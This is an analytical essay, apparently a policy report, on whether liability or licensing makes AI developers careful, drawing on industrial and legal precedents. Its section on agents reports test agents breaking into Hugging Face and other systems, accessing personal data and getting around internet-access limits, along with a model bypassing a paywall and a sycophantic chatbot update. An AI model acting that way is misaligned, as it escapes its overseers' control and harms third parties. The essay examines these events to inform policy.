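Manufacturers used small companies to escape liability before well owners did. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries in which workers handled substances that could make them ill many years later. A large manufacturer that expects lawsuits can hand the dangerous step to a small separate company, which may have closed by the time anyone develops cancer. American courts became more favorable to such workers in the 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish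 to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

That estimate is much less reliable than the Texas results. Ringleb and Wiggins compared dangerous industries with safer ones, and Boomhower warns that these industries may differ in other ways that affect the number of small companies. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found less sign of an increase in the number of small companies. It examined unintended releases of toxic chemicals in American states, some of which made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste. Small companies may have specialized in riskier processes to take advantage of their partial protection from liability, but there were not necessarily more of them.

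Alberini and Austin's main result is more encouraging for Weil. When they allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which law a state adopts, they found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. A state with many spills has more reason to pass a strict law, so a simple comparison can make the law look useless. But the result depends on making the adjustment correctly, which is hard to check.

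Training a frontier model is too expensive for most small companies, so developers could not copy the chemical industry exactly. They could more easily hand small companies risky work that needs less money, such as running an autonomous agent for customers. The law would encourage this if it made only the company running the agent liable, but not if it also made the developer liable.

### Aircraft, medical implants and research

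Lawsuits by customers raise a different problem, because customers can often prevent accidents themselves. By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft faced claims over planes they had built decades before. In 1994, Congress barred most product-liability claims against manufacturers over small aircraft that were more than 18 years old. The law immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet. Lawsuits against manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

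In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the age limit to test how pilots and owners responded. A maker can do little to redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety when the plane turns 18 should come from the people who fly and maintain it. In a 2008 working paper, they describe a sample of 20,000 aircraft that they followed from 1982 to 2003. Half had been in an accident, a far higher share than in the whole fleet, so they weighted the figures to correct for this.

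Ending aircraft manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners retired old planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Pilots have more power to prevent accidents that don't involve mechanical failure, and these accidents fell notably. People seem to have been more careful when they or their families could no longer sue the manufacturer.

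Ball could cite this as evidence that suing AI developers would make their business customers careless. A bank that expected to recover its losses from the developer might check an AI agent's work less often. But the study does not test whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because it deliberately excludes their choices. AI developers can also keep changing a model that runs on their own servers, so liability could still make the model safer long after release. And the argument does not apply to strangers, who have no control over how anyone trains or uses the model.

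Ball's larger worry is that liability discourages useful inventions. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this by comparing American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research spending and new product launches. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. But where those costs were very high, liability reduced innovation.

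The increase came mostly from research into products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims over unsafe designs. But Viscusi and Moore did not measure accidents, so some of this research may not have made anyone safer. We also can't tell from their figures where the turning point would be for AI, because the punitive damages Weil proposes could easily exceed anything faced by the manufacturers they studied.

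Liability can also discourage innovation by companies that nobody has sued. Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had failed began suing DuPont because the implants' maker, a small company called Vitek, had gone bankrupt. DuPont had supplied only a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. It won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it earned from those sales. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to the makers of many permanent implants.

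In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. They report that implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly. The suppliers could avoid the lawsuits by giving up sales to implant makers, which were a tiny part of their business. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect such suppliers.

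A frontier developer might treat hospitals or small medical startups the same way and refuse them access to its model because they bring in little money and expose it to many potential lawsuits. It would be much less willing to give up its next flagship model. Liability could therefore eliminate some useful but minor applications of AI while hardly slowing the race. Fewer patents are not always a loss, since some of the implants that were never developed might have hurt people, but Galasso and Luo could not tell how many.

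### Why lawsuits did little for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is more like AI than aircraft or implants are, because attackers keep adapting and victims often cannot tell who is to blame. American companies that lose people's personal data have faced lawsuits for many years, and many have bought insurance against them. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) say they think this has done little to make computer systems more secure, and they treat it as a warning for AI.

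One reason is that victims of data leaks struggle to win lawsuits. A woman whose details leak from a shop may have lost the same details in several other leaks, so she can rarely prove which one led a thief to her bank account. Many American courts also dismiss claims from people whose data nobody has yet misused.

Insurers might have made up for this by demanding better security, as they did in the Texas oil industry. But they had little reliable data on which precautions worked, and attackers changed their methods before the data could accumulate. Many insurers relied on questionnaires instead of inspections. Trout also cites critics of regulation by insurance in general, who complain that insurers underprice risks to win customers and encourage them to comply superficially or hide information.

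For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation so that attorney–client privilege will keep its findings out of court. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a report at all. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and its insurer learns less about which precautions failed.

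Much of this would probably apply to AI. If a model misbehaved, its developer's lawyers would have the same reason to keep the investigation secret, and insurers would have even less data on AI catastrophes than on stolen passwords. Ramakrishnan's fear that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers therefore has a precedent.

There are also reasons to expect liability to work better for AI. Cyber insurers have many thousands of customers, too many to inspect closely, whereas an insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful. More importantly, most of the lawsuits were against companies that had been hacked. The makers of the flawed software usually escaped liability because their license agreements disclaimed it. American cybersecurity is therefore a poor test of Weil's plan, which would make the developer pay.

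Cyber insurers also became stricter once they had lost enough money. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many raised their prices and refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Insurers could learn from those claims because they were frequent and insurers could see which missing precaution had let the attackers in. They might not get the same chance to learn from an AI catastrophe.

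None of these studies measures the effect of liability in a race where the first company to finish takes most of the reward and a mistake could kill millions of people. Texas oil producers compete hard, but the second company to pump a barrel of oil can sell it for as much as the first. The effect of liability on catastrophes would also be hard to measure because catastrophes are so rare. Three other cases come closer to parts of the problem because they allow a comparison between the threat of paying damages and the need for official permission.

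### Cruise and its California permits

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8m and $12m. GM had lost $732m on Cruise in the previous three months, or about $8m a day, so the settlement cost roughly as much as one to one and a half days of those losses.

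Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise much more. Three weeks after the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials also said Cruise had not initially shown them video of the car dragging the woman, which Cruise disputed. The company soon stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff.

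Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to expand. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10bn. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

Nobody can say how much of that investment Cruise would have lost anyway, since it was already losing money quickly and the publicity alone would have hurt it. But if the suspension destroyed even 5% of $10bn, the loss was $500m, more than 40 times the largest reported settlement. The race made the suspension more damaging, because every month off the road extended Waymo's lead. Race pressure can therefore make a company more afraid of losing its permits.

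Fear of losing its California permits did not make Cruise careful enough. It expanded quickly and handled the accident badly. Like liability, a severe penalty can also tempt a company to conceal what happened. And California could accept the risk of waiting for an accident before withdrawing permission, because one taxi, unlike a frontier model, could not hurt very many people.

### A vaccine race without lawsuits

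During the race to develop Covid-19 vaccines, the US government removed nearly all liability for vaccine makers but still required them to get regulatory permission. Under a federal declaration in March 2020, people injured by a vaccine could not sue its maker for damages unless the maker had committed willful misconduct. They could apply to a government compensation program instead.

If fear of damages were the main reason drug companies were careful, the race for a COVID-19 vaccine should have been dangerous. The first companies to finish stood to earn billions of dollars, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. But they could not sell one without authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency wanted large trials, and in October it asked for safety data on at least half of the participants for at least two months after their last dose.

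This rule slowed Pfizer, the leading company, which announced that it would not apply for authorization until the third week of November because it needed to collect the safety data. Its trial had about 44,000 participants and found the vaccine 95% effective. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

Russia's government was less strict. It approved the Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after testing it on only 76 people and before starting a large trial. The vaccine later appeared to work well, so Russia may have been lucky, but its decision shows that a race could lead to approval with very little evidence if officials allowed it.

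Needing permission may not be the only reason the American companies were careful. Established drug makers had valuable reputations to protect, and in September 2020 nine of them publicly promised not to seek approval until a large trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. The government had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, and several companies could profit without finishing first, so the reward for finishing first was smaller than it might be in AI.

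Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that liability must be the main instrument. The companies ran large trials and waited for safety data even though they faced almost no risk of paying damages. Because the same rule applied to all of them, none could gain an advantage in the American market by skipping the wait.

Waiting also risked lives, since more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid by the time Pfizer applied. The FDA could at least be fairly confident that it would learn something by waiting, because scientists had long known how to run a vaccine trial. An AI regulator would have no equally reliable test to wait for.

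### Capped liability for nuclear power

Vaccine makers were shielded from most liability for a few years, but American nuclear operators' liability has been limited since 1957. Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees victims some compensation but limits what the industry pays.

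Each large American reactor now carries about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166m per reactor, however careful they have been. With about 95 reactors, that makes roughly $16bn in total. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. In 2016, the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190bn, nearly 12 times the American total.

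This system resembles Friedman's shared residual liability, except that the contributions are much smaller. The operators' own losses probably give them a stronger reason to be careful. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1bn.

In the US nuclear industry, licensing does much of what liability might otherwise do to keep operators careful. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can close one before an accident happens. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Nobody had been hurt, so nobody could sue for damages, but the plant stayed closed for about two years.

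No American reactor has had an accident on the scale of Fukushima. It is impossible to know how much licensing contributed to this, because such accidents would be rare in any case. Stricter licensing rules after Three Mile Island also helped make new reactors slower and more expensive to build. Some of the electricity that could have come from reactors that were never built came from coal instead, and coal pollution kills people every year.

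Licensing seems to have kept working when nuclear operators came under more commercial pressure. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies competing in electricity markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. It found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved by some measures, though some people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

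An owner in a competitive market loses money whenever its reactor is shut, so it has good reason to avoid both breakdowns and orders from the regulator. But these companies were competing to run existing reactors efficiently, using technology that inspectors understood, and had nothing to gain from being the first to build a more powerful reactor.

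## How AI developers have behaved under lawsuits, incidents and competition

Families began suing chatbot makers in 2024. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' computers. Both companies changed some of their practices afterwards, but lawsuits were only one of the pressures on them.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to a character on the company's app, Character.AI. On the day she sued, the company announced a pop-up message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It made larger changes over the next year, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her suit and several others. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company promised parental controls within a week and introduced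 them within about a month.

| Change | What had just happened | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds a self-harm message (October 2024) | Garcia sued the same day | Press interest in the death |
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers (December 2024) | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | Work that had already begun |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls (September 2025) | The Raines had sued a month earlier | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and a Senate hearing |
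| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | More families had sued | The FTC inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill to ban such chatbots for minors |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model Raine used, from ChatGPT (February 2026) | More families had sued over it | Nearly all users had moved to newer models |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced Character.AI, but it can mislead. Three days is too short to build and test a new model, so the company must have started work on its model for teenagers before the Texas families sued. Garcia's suit may have prompted that work, or the company may have planned it anyway. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. That is weak evidence about its motives, since a company being sued has good reason not to say that the suit made it change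 its product.

Meta responded to publicity without facing a similar lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation, and about two weeks after the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. OpenAI and Character.AI might therefore have made some of their changes even if nobody had been able to sue.

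In April 2025, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, many users missed the old model's warmth, and the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. The Raines sued later that month. Customers who like a chatbot's flattery will not punish the company for it, so lawsuits can add a deterrent here even though the victims are users.

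Lawsuits over harm to strangers are a better test of additional deterrence. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several, including one over a man who killed his mother in Connecticut and one by the widow of a man shot at Florida State University. There is little evidence yet of what these suits have changed. One change that did help strangers came from government pressure instead. In February 2026, an attacker killed five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company, which then said it would refer more cases to the police.

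The number of lawsuits was still growing in late November 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia had sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states filed separately but use the same lawyers, and that many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta had settled in August. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents victims, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Hindustan Times' roundup reports no verdict in any of the cases it lists, including the Raines'. OpenAI has denied causing Adam Raine's death and blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

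Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for at least $2.035bn, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state based that figure on the number of its children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. About one in 80 Americans lives in Oregon, so the same sum per person nationwide would be roughly $160bn. No court has accepted the figure, and judges may reject most of it. But if several states won on that scale, damages for ordinary harm to users could become large enough to affect OpenAI's plans.

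The suit also suggests that serious problems remained after two years of litigation. Oregon says that until August 2026 a child over 13 could open a ChatGPT account without a parent's confirmed permission. It accuses OpenAI of pursuing the youth market with a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that version with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. ChatGPT offered no source of help in a quarter of cases.

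Most of the changes OpenAI and Character.AI made after the suits were additions to products already on sale. Character.AI gave up more by turning away minors, though it said they were fewer than a tenth of its users. None of the changes in the table required a company to delay its next model, so they provide little evidence about whether liability can slow a race.

### The launch of GPT-4o

The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI says that its testing was thorough.

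The accusation predates the lawsuit. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that some OpenAI staff had felt pressured to finish the safety tests within a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

If the accusation is true, fear of losing attention to Google outweighed both OpenAI's concern for its reputation and the general threat of being sued. We can't infer from this how OpenAI would behave once lawsuits had begun, because Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was five months away. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. By then Garcia's suit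 was six months old, but OpenAI was not a defendant.

### Paying for pirated books

The clearest case of liability changing a developer's behavior concerns copyright rather than safety. In its early years, Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books to train its models. By 2024 it had started buying printed books and scanning them. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company had grown less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". Anthropic hired someone to run the new program in February 2024, six months before authors filed that lawsuit, so the prospect of being sued was enough. But it kept the pirated copies, which led to most of its later legal trouble.

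Anthropic could fix this problem by buying and scanning books, which cost it millions of dollars but didn't require holding back a model for months while researchers worked on an unsolved question. Liability should work best for precautions like these, and the case suggests that it does.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5bn plus interest to settle a copyright suit, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The $1.5bn was about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only about eight days' revenue by the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8bn. Because courts take years, a company that expects to grow this fast can expect damages to be a smaller share of its income by the time it pays them. It therefore has less to fear from liability, and may decide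 to focus on winning the race and compensate victims later.

### AI agents that broke into other organizations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably done it.

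Anthropic had similar failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four cases in which its models reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic says an error in tests with a partner left the models connected to the internet. One model changed settings on another organization's system and gained access to somebody's personal data. Anthropic told everyone affected but has not named them publicly.

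These are the closest incidents so far to the warning shots in Weil's plan. They showed that developers could lose control of their agents, but did limited damage. Under Weil's rules, a jury could make the developers pay damages for the larger catastrophe they had risked. Under existing law, a victim could expect to recover at most the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and might not recover even that if a court treated it as purely financial loss. In another incident, Anthropic's model Claude, without permission, got past a paywall to read voter totals that were already public. It is hard to see what damages anyone could claim for that, but the incident shows the same failure to obey limits.

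In late September, after the Hugging Face attack, a public-interest law group, rather than Hugging Face itself, sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The group wants the court to order OpenAI to prevent further attacks. Such an order would work more like regulation than damages. But a judge would have to decide what precautions OpenAI should take, with less technical help than a specialized agency would have.

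An organization may have good reasons not to sue when an AI agent breaks into its computers. It might rely on the developer's models, prefer a private settlement, or not want to reveal how poorly it protected its systems. Anthropic made claims possible by telling the affected organizations, which might otherwise never have learned who was responsible. If few victims sue even when they know, developers will expect to pay for only a small share of such accidents.

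### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies stopped some of their work after these incidents:

| Developer | What it stopped | How long | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | Safety concerns after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Safety concerns after the Hugging Face attack |
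| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no end date announced | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks |
| Anthropic | Some outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Its models' access to outside systems |
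| Anthropic | The first stage of training for a new flagship model | More than a month | Better protection against theft |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Press Trust of India connected the September pause to a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

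None of these reported reasons is fear of a lawsuit. The companies might avoid mentioning such a fear, but the damages they could expect from the incidents were probably too small to justify such long interruptions. A second break-in would have carried more legal risk, because the developer could hardly claim it was unforeseeable, and a jury might find the developer reckless and award punitive damages. Liability may therefore have contributed to the pauses, along with fear of regulators, embarrassment and alarm.

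Anthropic's longest pause fits the redundancy argument better. According to NDTV, Anthropic delayed the new model to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. A thief could use a stolen model to hurt strangers, but Anthropic would also lose an asset it had spent a fortune on, so it had a strong reason to pause even if no victim could have sued.

The pauses also show that a company in a race will sometimes accept an expensive delay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 13% a month. If a month's delay set that growth back by a month, Anthropic would lose about $2bn in a quarter, more than it agreed to pay the authors. This figure is only an illustration, because a delayed model need not hold back all of a company's sales. But the company's willingness to risk such a loss suggests that its leaders thought the danger of theft was serious.

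Still, most of these pauses lasted weeks, and competition continued. Anthropic warned investors that pausing could leave it behind its rivals. By late October, the blogger thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A government order had a more immediate effect. In June, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic restored access after the government lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a regulator can stop a frontier model quickly, but not that officials will stop the right ones. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had called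 the company a supply-chain risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. More than 90 pages of the filing describe things that could go wrong.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It says that victims could sue and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic isn't sure its contracts would protect it when an agent deletes a customer's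 data or moves money by mistake. Anthropic also says it is unsettled whether an agent's actions would legally count as a product, a service or something else.

These warnings are partly a response to another kind of liability. If a company hides a serious risk, investors who lose money can sue it, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of. But investors can't sue merely because a company took a risk it had disclosed.

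In 2025, Trout doubted that Anthropic could cover an unexpected $20bn bill without new investment. But the filing also shows that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic held about $132bn in cash and short-term investments, more than the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina. Liability for a disaster of that size could now give Anthropic a much stronger reason to be careful.

But Anthropic has promised much of its future money to suppliers. The *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, reported that it must pay about $450bn for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is between $45bn and $64bn a year, compared with revenue of about $67bn a year at its third-quarter pace. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left. The contracts also make any long pause dangerous, because Anthropic would still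 owe these payments while its sales suffered.

### Caution that depends on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling more dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

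The dangers had not shrunk, and Anthropic could still be sued for harm it caused. The new condition depends on its rivals' progress, as one would expect if race pressure were strong. A defender could reply that Anthropic was being honest about a promise it could never have kept alone. Anthropic did pause some work later in the year, but the pause lasted weeks rather than continuing until every danger was under control.

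In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

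A week after the essay, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

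This behavior is to be expected in the two-company race, even though it looks hypocritical. A company in such a race might sincerely ask for a common rule while going as fast as it could. Shareholders' impatience does not fully explain Anthropic's behavior, because its founders will control just over half of the votes on most matters after it goes public.

Amodei's appeal also has less flattering explanations. It came nine days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, when Anthropic had been losing ground, and a slowdown helps whoever is behind. Asking for rules that may never come also requires little sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, made a more convincing one. He gave up shares he had not yet earned when he resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, but his departure did nothing to stop the race.

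### Lobbying over who pays

Developers have also tried to influence liability law, and they disagree about it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures and let the state sue developers who broke the rules, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm and instead hold developers liable for catastrophes they caused. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

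Anthropic's preference supports Weil's view that developers know better than officials which precautions to take. It could also mean that Anthropic expected early enforcement to restrict it more than a distant threat of damages would. SB 53, which California enacted a year later with Anthropic's support, creates no comparable liability for catastrophes.

According to *Wired*, OpenAI supported a 2026 Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for accidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1bn of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

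OpenAI's support is informative because the bill would have protected it from some claims it could pay. Protection from the largest claims is worth little to a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway, but OpenAI could survive a $1bn judgment, and perhaps one many times larger. The bill would have removed ordinary negligence claims for harm that is severe but that the developer can still pay for, which is where liability should deter best. It would have kept liability for recklessness, so developers would still have had some reason to take care.

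At the federal level, the companies have argued mostly about whether states should regulate AI at all. In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that backs candidates who favor a single national framework, and Anthropic gave $20m to an opposing group. These campaigns concern many kinds of regulation, so the spending does not measure how much the companies fear liability.

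Even a lobbying campaign against liability alone would not prove that liability makes companies careful. Suppose a new rule would cost a developer $1bn a year in damages if it took no new precautions. If the developer could prevent nearly all of the accidents by spending $100m on safety, the rule would cost it little more than $100m, so it would spend no more than that on lobbying to defeat the rule. If it knew no way to prevent the accidents, it would be willing to spend up to $1bn. Strong opposition may therefore come from companies that expect to pay damages however careful they are.
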